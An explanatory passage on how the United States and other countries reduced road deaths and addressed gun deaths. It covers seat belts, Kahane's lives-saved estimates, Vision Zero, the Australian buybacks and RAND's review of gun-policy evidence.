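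Seat belts also depended on people choosing to wear them. For 1974 the government required a device that kept many new cars from starting until the people in front had buckled up. Drivers hated it, and Congress banned the requirement within the year. Most people still did not wear belts in 1984, when New York passed the first state law requiring it. Airbags took even longer. Regulators first proposed automatic protection around 1970, a later administration scrapped the rule, and the Supreme Court overturned that decision in 1983. Frontal airbags became compulsory only in the late 1990s.

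Campaigners such as Mothers Against Drunk Driving, founded in 1980, helped make drunk driving shameful as well as illegal. Congress pressed states to raise the drinking age to 21 and later to adopt a blood alcohol limit of 0.08 per cent. The share of road deaths in crashes with an alcohol-impaired driver fell from 48 per cent in 1982 to 30 per cent in 2024 (the 2024 figure is from the National Safety Council's *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026*). Utah lowered its limit to 0.05 per cent, and its rate of fatal crashes fell by about 20 per cent between 2016 and 2019, compared with 6 per cent in the rest of the country. One state over three years is thin evidence, but it suggests that the lower limit reduced fatal crashes.

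Roads and medical care also changed. Engineers put barriers between opposing lanes and made signposts that break when a car hits them. In 1966 undertakers ran about half of American ambulance services, often with hearses. The new law led to national standards for ambulances and their crews. Some crews now give blood transfusions before patients reach hospital. This cuts deaths among those with severe bleeding by 37 per cent, according to a November 2026 NHTSA press release, *Trump's Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*.

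### Counting people who did not die

Nobody can identify the people saved by seat belts, since most of them never appear in a database of deaths. The NHTSA statistician Charles Kahane estimated their number by working backwards from recorded deaths in *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies* (2015).

He starts from NHTSA's evaluations of each technology, which typically compare deaths in cars built just before and just after a model gained it, with controls for other differences. In these evaluations, an energy-absorbing steering column cuts driver deaths in head-on crashes between vehicles by 12.1 per cent. A three-point belt cuts the remaining deaths by 42 per cent, and an airbag cuts those still left by 25.3 per cent. Of 1,000 drivers who would have died in such crashes in 1960 cars without belts, 879 would still die with the column, 510 with the column and belt, and 381 with all three.

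In practice, the records contain only the 381 deaths. Kahane therefore removes the technologies one at a time, newest first. Without airbags, the 381 deaths become 381 ÷ 0.747, or 510. Without belts as well, they become 879, and without the steering column too, 1,000. The three technologies together saved 619 people. Removing them in another order would give the same total but might change how many of the lives saved are attributed to each technology.

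Applied to actual deaths, the method gives 613,501 lives saved from 1960 to 2012. These are the largest contributors, along with two smaller ones:

| Technology | Lives saved in 2012 | Lives saved, 1960–2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Seat belts | 15,485 | 329,715 |
| Energy-absorbing steering assemblies | 2,407 | 79,989 |
| Frontal airbags | 2,930 | 42,856 |
| Better door locks | 1,127 | 42,135 |
| Safer instrument panels and head padding | 1,350 | 34,477 |
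| Side-impact protection, including airbags | 1,512 | 32,288 |
| Child seats | 357 | 9,891 |
| Electronic stability control | 1,362 | 6,169 |

The timing supports the large figure for seat belts. Kahane estimates that vehicle technologies saved 4,835 people in 1984 and more than 11,000 in 1988, after many states had passed belt laws. Cars changed little in those four years. If these estimates are right, each year of delay in getting people to buckle up led to thousands of additional deaths.

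NHTSA's *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives* gives a newer total of more than 860,000 deaths prevented from 1968 to 2019. It credits all of them to the agency's standards, which overstates the standards' effect because manufacturers introduced some of the technologies voluntarily. *Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS* (Simons, Blincoe and Kahane, 2024) separates voluntary from required installation and attributes 63 per cent of the net benefits to the government's requirements. This split is uncertain, because a company may install a technology voluntarily when it expects a rule to require it soon.

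The technologies cost just over $1 trillion in 2019 dollars, including the extra fuel that heavier cars burn. That is about $1.2 million per death prevented, without counting the injuries avoided. Savings on medical care, lost work, property damage and the like were $3.7 trillion, so the standards paid for themselves even without putting a value on life. The benefits were $17.3 trillion when lost quality of life is included.

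Kahane calls part of his method a "leap of faith" because he has to assume that the people saved exist. He also assumes that people would have driven just as far and in the same way without the technologies, though he doubts this because rising deaths might have led the public to demand lower speed limits or stricter licensing. Christopher Jensen reported for FairWarning that NHTSA has conceded that no database could produce exact counts.

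In Kahane's figures, deaths of people in cars and light trucks, divided by all the miles driven in the country, fell by 81 per cent from 1960 to 2012. He estimates that this rate would still have fallen by 58 per cent if everyone had kept driving 1960 cars without seat belts. Better roads and medical care, less drunk driving and an ageing population therefore cut the risk by more than half, roughly as much as changes to vehicles did.

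### What the death rate means

NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) puts deaths in 2025 at 36,640, or 1.10 per 100 million miles, an exposure-adjusted rate. Dividing the first number by the second gives the distance Americans drove:

36,640 ÷ 1.10 × 100 million ≈ 3.33 trillion miles

The agency's own mileage figures add up to 3.32 trillion, and the small difference comes from rounding.

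| Year | Deaths | Billion miles driven | Deaths per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1921 | 13,253 | 55 | 24.08 |
| 1937 | 37,819 | 270 | 14.00 |
| 1965 | 47,089 | 888 | 5.30 |
| 1972 | 55,600 | 1,260 | 4.41 |
| 2014 | 32,744 | 3,026 | 1.08 |
| 2021 | 43,230 | 3,132 | 1.38 |
| 2025 | 36,640 | 3,324 | 1.10 |

At the 1921 death rate, about 800,000 people would have died over the miles driven in 2025. The total would be 700,000 at FHWA's 1923 rate of 21.02 deaths per 100 million miles, and 620,000 at the National Safety Council's rate of 18.65 for the same year. The spread shows that the early mileage figures are rough estimates.

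The calculation shows how much safer a mile of driving has become, but it does not measure how many lives safety measures saved. At 700,000 deaths a year, about one American in seven would eventually die on the road, and people would have driven far less or demanded much harsher rules long before deaths reached that level. Traffic has also changed. Cars in 1921 often shared the road with children and pedestrians, while many of today's miles are driven on motorways where nobody walks.

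### Do safer cars make drivers careless?

In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* that the new standards had not reduced road deaths. He reasoned that drivers weigh the danger of a crash against the benefit of arriving sooner, so if crashes become less dangerous, some people will drive faster or less carefully.

Suppose new equipment cuts a driver's chance of dying in a crash by 40 per cent. If drivers respond by driving less carefully and have two thirds more crashes, as many drivers die as before (0.6 × 1.67 ≈ 1). More pedestrians die because the equipment doesn't protect them, so total deaths can be higher than they were without the standards.

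Peltzman used data from 1947 to 1965 to predict how many people would have died on the roads in the following years without regulation, based on factors such as income, alcohol consumption and the number of young drivers. Total deaths roughly matched his prediction, but fewer car occupants and more pedestrians died than he predicted.

His test came too early to settle the question. Many cars on the road in 1972 predated the standards, and few people wore belts. Kahane estimates that vehicle technologies saved 2,226 people that year, about 4 per cent of all road deaths. A prediction of total deaths could easily be wrong by that much.

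Pedestrian deaths provide a better test, because Peltzman's theory implies that they should rise as drivers become better protected. They fell from about 7,500 in 1975 to 4,109 in 2009, while wearing a seat belt went from rare to normal and airbags became standard. Fewer people may have been walking, so the decline does not settle the question. In 2003 the economists Alma Cohen and Liran Einav compared states that introduced belt laws at different times and found no significant increase in deaths among people outside cars. They also found that belts saved fewer lives than NHTSA assumed.

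Antilock brakes fit Peltzman's theory better. In an experiment with Munich taxis in the 1980s, drivers whose cabs had antilock brakes drove more aggressively and crashed about as often as those without them. Drivers may respond to antilock brakes but not to collapsible steering columns because they can feel better brakes working every day, while the column makes no difference until a crash. Overall, the evidence suggests that riskier driving cancels part of the benefit of some devices, but not most of the benefit of belts. Kahane assumes that it cancels nothing, so his totals are probably somewhat too high.

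### Sweden and the rest of the world

In 1997 the Swedish parliament adopted Vision Zero, the goal that nobody should die or suffer serious injury on the roads. Its premise is that people will always make mistakes, so those who design roads and vehicles must keep the mistakes from being fatal. Under the policy, speed limits should depend on what a human body can survive, which is about 30 kilometres per hour where cars and pedestrians mix.

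Under the policy, Sweden converted many wide rural roads to a "2+1" layout, in which a cable barrier separates the two directions and the overtaking lane alternates between them. A driver who drifts across the centre hits the cable instead of oncoming traffic. Deaths on these roads fell by around three quarters.

Swedish road deaths fell from 541 in 1997 to a little over 200 a year in the early 2020s, or about 2 per 100,000 people. The American rate for 2025 is about 11 per 100,000. At the Swedish rate, roughly 30,000 fewer Americans would die on the road each year. Part of the gap is because Americans drive more, but Sweden's death rate per mile is also less than half the American one.

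Vision Zero was not the only reason Swedish road deaths fell. They had already been falling for more than 25 years when it was adopted, and Britain, Norway and the Netherlands reached similarly low rates under other policies. These countries took many of the same measures, including lower speeds in towns, strict drink-driving laws and frequent police checks. Adopting the slogan without making roads safer achieves little. Los Angeles promised in 2015 to end traffic deaths within ten years, but they rose from fewer than 200 that year to more than 300 in 2023.

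The United States has fallen behind other rich countries on road safety. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that US road deaths per person fell by 31 per cent between 2000 and 2013, compared with an average of 56 per cent in 19 other rich countries.

About 1.19 million people worldwide died on the roads in 2021, according to the World Health Organization. Low- and middle-income countries had 92 per cent of the deaths but about 60 per cent of the vehicles. Many of their vehicles lack safety equipment that rich countries have required for decades, and more of their people walk or ride motorcycles. Worldwide deaths fell about 5 per cent from 2010 to 2021, even as the number of vehicles more than doubled.

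### Since 2020

American driving fell by about a quarter in the second quarter of 2020, compared with a year earlier, but almost as many people died in crashes. The death rate rose from 1.09 to 1.43 per 100 million miles driven. Traffic deaths then rose to 43,230 in 2021, the most since 2005.

Claims Journal's *US Traffic Deaths Fall in First Half of 2026* (2026), a Reuters report, gives experts' explanations for the rise in the American traffic death rate during the pandemic. Roads were emptier, some drivers thought the police were less likely to ticket them, and some drove after drinking or taking drugs at home. The rate rose much more than in other developed countries, which also had lockdowns and empty roads, so the pandemic alone cannot explain the increase.

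US traffic deaths have fallen since the spring of 2022. NHTSA estimates that 16,750 people died in the first half of 2026, a rate of 1.02 per 100 million miles driven, which is the second-lowest half-year rate on record. The National Safety Council counts 18,460 deaths for the same months because it includes deaths on private property and deaths up to 100 days after a crash, while NHTSA includes only those within 30 days. Both counts fell by 2 to 2.5 per cent from a year earlier, though nearly all of the decline in NHTSA's figures came in the first three months.

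The decline began four years before the 2026 safety plan that NHTSA promotes in its press release, so the plan cannot explain it. Some of the fall is probably a return to normal after an exceptionally bad period. Deaths in 2025 were still slightly above those of 2019, and TRIP's *Addressing America's Traffic Safety Crisis* (2026) reports that they were 3 per cent higher than in 2015.

People outside cars have gained least. Pedestrian deaths rose by more than 80 per cent between 2009 and 2022, and most of the increase happened after dark. Larger vehicles are one likely reason. The insurers' institute found in 2023 that pickups, SUVs and vans with tall bonnets were about 45 per cent more likely to kill a pedestrian they hit than cars with low, sloping ones. Pedestrian deaths fell by 8 per cent in 2025, according to NHTSA's *Early Estimates of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate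 by Sub-Categories* (2026). TRIP still counts 6,529 pedestrian deaths that year, and 1,148 cyclist deaths, the latter up 4 per cent from the year before. American vehicle standards have done little for people outside the vehicle. Of the 613,501 lives saved in Kahane's total, fewer than 3,000 were those of pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists.

Driverless cars may help pedestrians more. Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs driverless taxis in several American cities. Kusano and colleagues (2025), most of them Waymo employees, compared 56.7 million miles of this driving with human driving in the same cities. Waymo's cars had 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, and 85 per cent fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury or worse.

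These differences are too large to be chance, but 56.7 million miles are too few to show much about deaths. At the national rate, human drivers would have had fewer than one fatal injury over that distance. A fleet would have to cover about 270 million miles without any deaths to show with 95 per cent confidence that its death rate was below the national average. One company's results are also weak evidence about others. In October 2023 a driverless car from Cruise, a competitor, dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street after another car had knocked her into its path, and California suspended the company's permits.

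### What the adaptation cost

The greatest harm came from delay, because people kept dying of injuries that engineers already knew how to prevent. Researchers were studying how car interiors injured people in the 1940s, but the first federal standards came more than twenty years later. For well over a decade after that, most occupants did not use their seat belts, and the fight over airbags lasted nearly thirty years.

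People also came to see many traffic deaths as normal. According to Streetsblog, Itai Vardi traced how an early "moral panic" over these deaths gave way to a matter-of-fact tone. Norton's *Four Paradigms* (2015) warns against assuming that Americans in the 1920s already tolerated traffic deaths this much, since they objected loudly but wanted different solutions. According to an NHTSA study cited by Claims Journal, crashes directly cost American society about $340 billion a year, or $1.37 trillion including lost quality of life.

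Streets also lost most of their other uses, which these figures don't measure. Children can't play in most streets, and people who can't drive are less free to get around than they once were. History News Network reports that Los Angeles police used to ticket tens of thousands of pedestrians a year for jaywalking, with fines of up to $250. In 2023 California told its police to stop ticketing jaywalkers unless the pedestrian was in immediate danger of a collision.

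## Civilian firearms, 1930s to today

Guns killed more than 46,000 Americans in 2023, according to *Gun-Related Beliefs as Predictors of Gun Policy Support*, slightly more than died on the roads. But only about one gun death in a hundred is an accident. About 27,300 of the 2023 deaths were suicides and 17,900 were homicides. The two need separate treatment because a measure can reduce one without changing the other. A ban on rapid-firing rifles, for instance, might prevent some murders without reducing suicides, which require only one shot.

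### A stock that lasts for decades

The Small Arms Survey, a research project in Geneva, estimates in *Global Firearms Holdings* that civilians owned 857 million guns in 2017, up from 650 million in 2006. Armies had 133 million and police forces 23 million. The Survey estimates that 393 million of the civilian guns were in the United States. That is about 120 for every 100 residents, compared with 53 in Yemen, which ranked second, according to the South China Morning Post's *There are 857 million civilian guns in the world*. No exact count exists, and the research organisation RAND gave a range of 265 million to 393 million for the United States in *Evidence About Effects of Gun Policies Grows* (2023).

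Americans buy roughly 14 million new guns a year, so the stock of 393 million equals 28 years of purchases, and a well-kept gun can work for much longer than that. Safety standards for new cars eventually reached most of the fleet because old cars wore out. But a rule on new gun sales affects only a few per cent of the stock each year, and older guns keep changing hands through private sales, gifts and theft. In a 2016 federal survey of prisoners who had a gun during their crime, about 43 per cent had got it on the street or the underground market, and only about 10 per cent from a retail seller.

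The number of guns is also a poor measure of exposure. The World Economic Forum's *There are more guns than people in the US* (2018) cites a study in which 3 per cent of American adults owned half the country's guns. For suicide, it matters most whether a household has any gun, and a tenth one probably adds little risk, though it matters more for theft. Gun research has no equivalent of miles driven, so most studies compare deaths per head.

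### Broad ownership in the United States

Federal gun control began with the weapons of Prohibition-era gangsters. The National Firearms Act of 1934 put a $200 tax, about the price of a new submachine gun, on making or transferring machine guns and short-barrelled shotguns, and required owners to register them. Congress dropped handguns from the bill, although they were much more common in crime. In 1986 it closed the register to new machine guns, and registered ones have rarely been used in murders since. The restrictions began while few civilians owned machine guns, which is probably a large part of why they worked.

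The United States regulates ordinary guns mostly by limiting who may buy them. The Gun Control Act of 1968 barred some groups, such as people with felony convictions, from buying guns and required serial numbers on commercially made ones. Since the Brady Act of 1993, licensed dealers have had to arrange background checks on buyers, but federal law does not require checks for most sales between private individuals. In 2008 the Supreme Court held that the Constitution protects an individual's right to keep a handgun at home for self-defence, and in 2022 it extended that right to carrying one in public. These rulings make general confiscation legally impossible, and it would also be impractical.

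### Licences and army rifles in Switzerland

The Small Arms Survey estimates that Switzerland has about 28 civilian guns per 100 people. Many Swiss men do military service and keep their army rifle at home, and shooting is a popular sport. But buying most guns requires a permit, which the authorities refuse to people who have certain criminal records or seem dangerous. Carrying a loaded gun in public requires a separate licence, which few private citizens can get. In 2007 the army also stopped giving soldiers ammunition to keep at home.

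Gun ownership is common in Switzerland, but the country usually has fewer than 25 gun homicides a year in a population of about nine million. Widespread ownership therefore doesn't have to mean a high murder rate. Licensing may partly explain the low rate, but Switzerland is also rich and has little of the street violence that accounts for many American shootings. It has around 200 gun suicides a year, which is high for Europe.

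In 2003 and 2004 a reform cut the Swiss army by about half, so far fewer young men had a service weapon at home. The psychiatrist Thomas Reisch and colleagues found in 2013 that suicides then fell among men aged 18 to 43, but not among women of similar age or slightly older men. They estimated that other methods replaced only about 22 per cent of the gun suicides that the reform prevented. This is stronger evidence than a comparison between countries, because the men's access to guns changed for reasons unrelated to their mental health.

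The lethality of guns helps to explain the result. About 90 per cent of suicide attempts with a gun are fatal, against 53 per cent for hanging, according to *Evidence for Public Policies to Prevent Suicide Death in the United States*. At these rates, if 100 people who would have used a gun could not find one and all tried hanging instead, 53 would die rather than 90. Some of them might not attempt suicide at all, because the crisis might pass first.

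### The Australian buyback

In April 1996 a gunman killed 35 people at Port Arthur in Tasmania. Within two weeks Australia's federal and state governments had settled on the National Firearms Agreement. It banned most semi-automatic rifles and shotguns, and required every gun owner to have a licence, a "genuine reason" for owning one, and secure storage. The government paid market prices for the newly illegal guns and destroyed more than 650,000 of them.

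Leigh and Neill (2010), in *Do Gun Buybacks Save Lives?*, estimate that Australia's buyback removed about a fifth of the country's guns, while *The Port Arthur massacre and the National Firearms Agreement* puts the share at a third. Surveys suggest a larger fall in the share of households with a gun, from 15 per cent in 1992 to 8 per cent in 2000. The Sporting Shooters' Association of Australia (SSAA) objected that 93 per cent of its surveyed members who gave up a gun had replaced it almost immediately. Both findings can be true, since people who stay in a shooting association are the keenest owners.

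The gun suicide rate then fell by 65 per cent between 1995 and 2006, from 2.2 to 0.8 per 100,000 people, and the gun homicide rate fell by 59 per cent, from 0.37 to 0.15. There were about 300 fewer gun suicides and 40 fewer gun homicides a year. But gun deaths had been falling for years before 1996, and homicides without guns also fell by 59 per cent.

Several studies compare trends in gun deaths before and after the agreement. Chapman and colleagues (2006), in *Australia's 1996 gun law reforms*, found that gun suicides and gun homicides fell at least twice as fast afterwards. Baker and McPhedran (2007), in *Gun Laws and Sudden Death*, predicted later deaths from the earlier years and found that only gun suicides fell significantly below the prediction. Chapman had campaigned for gun control, and Baker and McPhedran had ties to shooters' groups, but their results differ less than their conclusions.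 *The Australian firearms buyback and its effect on gun deaths* tested for a sudden break in the data and found no large effect, though such a test can easily miss a gradual change.

A 20-year follow-up, which Macquarie University summarised, found that the yearly fall in total gun deaths sped up from 3 to 5 per cent. The change was significant for suicide but not for homicide. But deaths by other methods fell even faster over the same years, so the researchers said they could not attribute the improvement to the laws.

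Leigh and Neill tried to avoid this problem by comparing states. If the buyback reduced gun deaths, they should have fallen most where people handed in the most guns. They estimated that the buyback cut gun suicides by almost 80 per cent, with a similar but much less certain effect on gun homicides and no significant change in deaths by other means. This design is better than a national before-and-after comparison, but Australia has only eight states and territories, so one or two unusual ones can distort the result. The suicide estimate is also probably too high. It is larger than the whole national fall of 65 per cent, which would mean that without the buyback gun suicides would have risen after years of decline.

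Other studies suggest that the decline had earlier causes. *Declines in the Lethality of Suicide Attempts* attributes the fall in gun suicides to fewer attempts with guns, and finds that it began before the buyback. The trends estimated in *Method-Specific Suicide Mortality Trends in Australian Men from 1978 to 2017* imply that in New South Wales, gun suicides fell by about 5 per cent a year while hangings rose by about 2.6 per cent. After allowing for these trends, the model showed no significant further drop in the years after the agreement. Gilmour and colleagues (2018), in *The Effect of the Australian National Firearms Agreement*, found no extra fall in gun suicides among women, and a worse trend among men. But they gave more credit to broader state laws of 1991, the Los Angeles Times (2018) reported, and wanted the United States to go further than the 1996 agreement.

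*Synthetic Control Methodology for Examining Firearm Policy* describes a study that used *synthetic control*, a method that compares a country with a weighted mix of other countries. The study compared Australia with a mix drawn from 28 countries and found a significant fall in homicide but not in suicide. Most of the Australian studies found the opposite.

Ramchand and Saunders (2021) reviewed the evidence for RAND in *The Effects of the 1996 National Firearms Agreement in Australia*. They judged that the strongest evidence is consistent with a reduction in gun suicides, mass shootings and killings of women, but that other causes remain possible. That seems fair. The agreement probably reduced gun suicides moderately, though some of the reduction may have come from earlier laws. Its effect on total homicides is uncertain because Australia had so few gun homicides to prevent.

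Australia had 13 mass shootings with at least five victims killed between 1979 and 1996, and none in the next ten years. At the earlier rate, about seven would be expected in a decade, and the chance of having none would be about 1 in 1,300 if the shootings were independent of one another. They may not be, since one shooting can inspire another. New Zealand, which kept semi-automatic rifles legal, also went a long time without a mass shooting, until a gunman killed 51 people in Christchurch in 2019. Australia's next shooting on that scale was in 2018, when a man in Western Australia shot and killed six members of his family and himself.

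### After Bondi Beach

On 14 December 2025 a father and son attacked a Hanukkah festival at Bondi Beach in Sydney and killed 15 people. The father legally owned six guns. By then Australians had more guns than before Port Arthur. The Department of Home Affairs' *Record number of firearms in Australia show need for gun reform laws* (2026) reported 4,113,735 guns held under 929,741 licences. Because the population had grown faster, the rate had fallen from roughly 18 guns per 100 people before the first buyback to about 15.

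New South Wales then limited recreational hunters to four guns, and farmers and sport shooters to ten. It also shortened licences from five years to two. The Australian Prime Minister's *NSW first to get national gun buyback underway* estimates that the new rules affect up to 274,000 guns, about 24 per cent of those registered in the state, and about 50,000 licence holders. Most owners get between A$450 and A$1,000 per gun, with up to A$10,000 for valuable ones from early 2027.

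The buyback opened on 2 November 2026. Owners surrendered 1,949 guns in the first month and applied to hand in another 8,946, according to Xinhua's *Almost 2,000 guns surrendered in 1st month of buyback scheme* (2026). Together these make up 4 per cent of the possible total, but only six police stations were accepting guns, and 34 more were due to open in December. The Point's *The gun buyback can work, NSW shows us how*, from a think tank that supports the laws, reports that dealers' sales fell from about 5,000 guns a month to 2,000 after the laws passed, and that the number of guns in the state has fallen for the first time in decades.

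Only the Australian Capital Territory has joined New South Wales in the national gun buyback scheme. The Queenslander's *Buyback bookings* (2026) reports that Queensland, Tasmania and the Northern Territory declined to join, and that dealers say the rules are putting them out of business. NBN News' *NSW gun buyback scheme a step closer* (2026) reports that critics object that the scheme does not address crime.

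This buyback will probably also achieve less than the first because the new caps let owners keep up to four or ten guns. The 1996 agreement banned whole types of gun, and many households ended up with none. The new caps should reduce the number of guns that burglars can steal, but they will probably do little to prevent suicide. The Bondi attacker could still have kept four guns under a four-gun limit. The states also agreed to make citizenship a condition of most gun licences and to share criminal intelligence. These measures may matter more because they affect who can own a gun at all.

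### What American research supports

American states with strict gun laws tend to have fewer guns to begin with, so comparing their death rates with those of other states reveals little about the laws' effects. RAND's *The Science of Gun Policy* therefore relies on studies that follow states before and after a law changes. The fifth edition, the last one planned, uses 207 studies to assess 18 types of policy, up from 67 studies in the first edition (RAND 2026).

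RAND rates evidence as limited when at least one sound study finds a significant effect, moderate when two or more agree and no equally good study contradicts them, and supportive when at least three point the same way in different data. These are ratings of confidence, and a supportive rating can go with a small effect. Napoletano (2026), in *What 30 years of US gun policy research actually reveals*, summarises the main findings:

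| Outcome | Policy | Apparent effect | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide | Safe-storage laws | Fewer gun suicides among young people | Supportive |
| Suicide | Higher minimum age to buy a gun | Fewer gun suicides among young people | Supportive |
| Suicide | Waiting periods | Fewer gun suicides | Moderate |
| Suicide | Red-flag laws, under which courts can temporarily remove guns | Fewer gun suicides | Limited |
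| Homicide | Safe-storage laws | Fewer gun homicides among young people | Supportive |
| Homicide | "Stand your ground" laws, which widen the right to kill in self-defence | More homicides | Supportive |
| Homicide | "Shall-issue" laws, which entitle most adults to a permit to carry a gun | More homicides | Supportive |
| Homicide | Background checks by dealers | Fewer gun homicides | Moderate |
| Homicide | Gun bans for people under domestic violence restraining orders | Fewer killings of partners | Moderate |
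| Homicide | Waiting periods | Fewer homicides | Moderate |
| Homicide | Permits to purchase | Fewer homicides | Limited |

Safe-storage laws have the best evidence. They let households keep guns but make adults liable for leaving them where children can get them. *State Policies Regulating Firearms and Changes in Firearm Mortality* estimates that these laws cut total gun deaths by about 6 per cent from the fifth year on, with a plausible range from no reduction to 11 per cent. The estimated reduction in gun suicides at all ages is only 2 per cent.

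Background checks are more contested than the ratings suggest. The same study estimates that gun homicides were 7 per cent higher after states adopted them, with a range from 7 per cent lower to 23 per cent higher, so the checks may have had a useful benefit or none. One difficulty is that a check at the shop doesn't stop someone from later stealing or reselling the gun.

Opinion on carrying guns has changed the most. In the 1990s the economist John Lott argued that shall-issue laws reduced crime by making criminals fear armed victims. Most newer studies suggest the opposite. But states can do little with this finding because the Supreme Court's 2022 decision prevents them from requiring a special reason for a permit.

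Mass shootings are too rare for researchers to draw confident conclusions about how laws affect them. Limited evidence suggests that permit-to-purchase laws and bans on high-capacity magazines help. Researchers also know little about how gun laws affect hunting, the gun industry or defensive gun use. RAND stresses that a lack of good evidence does not mean a policy is ineffective.

Gun-rights advocates distrust the review. Williams, in *Billionaire-funded 5th edition of RAND's gun policy report*, published by the Second Amendment Foundation, argues that RAND's conclusions were predictable because the philanthropy Arnold Ventures paid for the work. The funding is a good reason to check the methods, but RAND rated many popular gun-control measures as unproven, which would be unlikely in a review written to please campaigners.

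### Protection and the burden on owners

Many Americans own a gun mainly for protection, and some need one more than others. A woman whose former partner is stalking her may not be able to wait ten days for one, and police may take an hour to reach a remote farm. Most owners never shoot anyone, but they face permits, fees and bans because of what other people do. Many also see ownership as a right they should not have to justify.

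How often guns protect people is very uncertain. Leigh and Neill cite estimates of successful self-defence in the United States that range from 75,000 to more than a million cases a year. The highest figures come from surveys of a few thousand people about a rare event. If 1 per cent of respondents wrongly reported using a gun in self-defence, the national estimate would include more than two million false cases. Official crime surveys probably miss some real cases, because only people who report having been victims are asked about self-defence.

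The risks at home are easier to measure. A study of nearly 29 million adults in California found that men who owned handguns died by suicide more than three times as often as men who did not, and women who owned them more than seven times as often as women who did not. Some people may buy a gun because they are already suicidal, but the higher risk lasted for years after the purchase. According to RAND, household gun ownership accounts for 60 per cent of the variation in suicide rates between US states. A gun probably adds more danger than it removes for an average household, though the balance can be different for someone who faces a specific threat and lives with nobody at risk of suicide.

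### Hospitals, streets and schools

Trauma care is the main remedy for shootings. In 2002 the sociologist Anthony Harris and colleagues estimated that, without the improvements in emergency medicine since 1960, the United States would have had 45,000 to 70,000 homicides a year in the late 1990s instead of 15,000 to 20,000. The estimate may be too high because it depends on the share of serious assaults that end in death, which also falls when people report more of the less severe ones. In Philadelphia, police officers often drive shooting victims to hospital themselves, and those victims are at least as likely to survive as those taken by ambulance. Better care prevents few gun suicide deaths, because most people who shoot themselves die before anyone can help.

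Violence interruption programmes, a form of avoidance, hire people with standing in a neighbourhood, often former gang members, to mediate disputes before someone shoots. In 2023, researchers from Johns Hopkins University estimated that one such programme in Baltimore had cut non-fatal shootings by about 23 per cent. Results in other cities range from large falls to no change, and an early programme in Pittsburgh may have made violence worse. A randomised trial in Chicago offered jobs and therapy to men at very high risk. Their arrests for shootings and killings fell by 65 per cent, but the trial's overall measure of serious violence did not change significantly. The work is also dangerous, and three of Baltimore's interrupters died in shootings between January 2021 and January 2022.

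Focused policing targets the small number of people and places that account for much of a city's gun violence. In Boston in the 1990s, police and community leaders met gang members, offered them help and warned that any shooting would bring enforcement against the whole group. Youth homicides fell by 63 per cent, though they were falling in other cities too. A review of 24 evaluations of similar schemes found that most schemes reduced crime, but none of the evaluations was a randomised trial, and those with better designs found smaller effects.

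Police can also stop far too many people. New York officers made about 685,000 street stops in 2011. Nearly nine in ten led to no arrest or summons, and most of the people stopped were Black or Latino. A judge ruled the practice unconstitutional in 2013. Stops fell by more than 90 per cent, and murders kept falling. A randomised trial in Philadelphia tested a gentler approach, in which workers cleaned up and planted vacant lots. Gun violence in the poorest neighbourhoods fell by 29 per cent.

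American schools have spent heavily on guards, cameras, locks and drills since the Columbine shooting of 1999. Fewer than 3 per cent of child homicides happen at school, so even perfect school security could prevent only a small share of them. A 2021 study of 133 school shootings and attempted shootings found that nearly three times as many people died where an armed guard was present. Schools with guards may have been more dangerous to begin with, but the study offers no evidence that guards reduced deaths. Other research found that police officers in schools reduced fights but increased suspensions and arrests, especially of Black pupils.

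Nearly all American public schools hold lockdown drills. Locking classroom doors is easy and probably saves lives, but nobody has shown that realistic simulations of attacks do. A 2021 study of social media posts around 114 schools found that signs of anxiety rose by 42 per cent and signs of depression by 39 per cent in the months after drills. The gun-control group Everytown took part in the study, and posts are a rough guide to mental health, but the US National Academies also advised against simulated attacks in 2025. Preparation can still fail, as it did in Uvalde, Texas, in 2022, when police waited more than an hour to confront a gunman who killed 19 children and two teachers.

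### The fall in American homicides since 2021

Murders in the United States rose by nearly 30 per cent in 2020, the largest one-year rise on record. Gun homicides peaked at 20,958 in 2021, then fell by more than a quarter to about 15,400 in 2024. In January 2026 the Council on Criminal Justice reported that homicides in 35 cities had fallen a further 21 per cent in 2025, and said the national homicide rate for that year could be the lowest ever recorded. Gun suicides, however, rose from 26,328 in 2021 to about 27,600 in 2024.

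The number of guns can't explain the fall in homicide, because Americans kept buying millions every year. Changes in state law don't explain it well either, because murders fell both in states with strict laws and in states that had recently begun to let people carry guns without a permit. In June 2022 Congress tightened checks on buyers under 21 and paid for violence prevention, but the decline had probably begun by then.

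Much of the fall in homicide was probably a return to normal. The pandemic had closed schools, courts and youth services, and relations between police and many residents broke down after a Minneapolis officer murdered George Floyd in 2020. Some improvement was likely after such a bad period, as with road deaths in Connecticut after 1955. But if homicide is now well below its pre-pandemic level, regression to the mean cannot explain the whole fall.

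Cities also spent federal relief money on police, summer jobs and violence interruption, and these may have helped. But interrupters work in a small number of neighbourhoods, so they cannot explain much of a national fall of more than a quarter. Many of these efforts began at about the same time, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. In April 2025 the Justice Department cancelled more than $150 million in grants for violence intervention, and homicides kept falling that year. This is only weak evidence against the programmes, since their effects may outlast the funding.

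### Guns that people make at home

Americans have always been free under federal law to make a gun for their own use. This used to take skill, but kits and 3D printers have made it easier. The resulting "ghost guns" have no serial number, so the police can almost never trace them to a buyer. Police forces sent about 1,600 of them for tracing in 2017 and more than 19,000 in 2021.

In 2022 the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), which enforces federal gun laws, ruled that many kits for building guns count as firearms, so their sellers would need a licence and would have to add serial numbers and run background checks. Manufacturers and gun owners sued, arguing that a box of unfinished parts is not a firearm under the Gun Control Act of 1968. On 26 March 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the rule by seven votes to two in *Bondi v. VanDerStok*. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that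 the Act covers at least some kits because buyers can readily turn them into working guns.

The decision was narrow. The challengers had argued that the ATF could not regulate any kit, so the Court did not have to decide which kits the Act covers, and makers of less complete kits can still bring their own cases. The Court interpreted a statute and did not consider the right to bear arms. A later administration could also rewrite the rule. Making a gun at home for personal use remains legal under federal law, though some states require a serial number.

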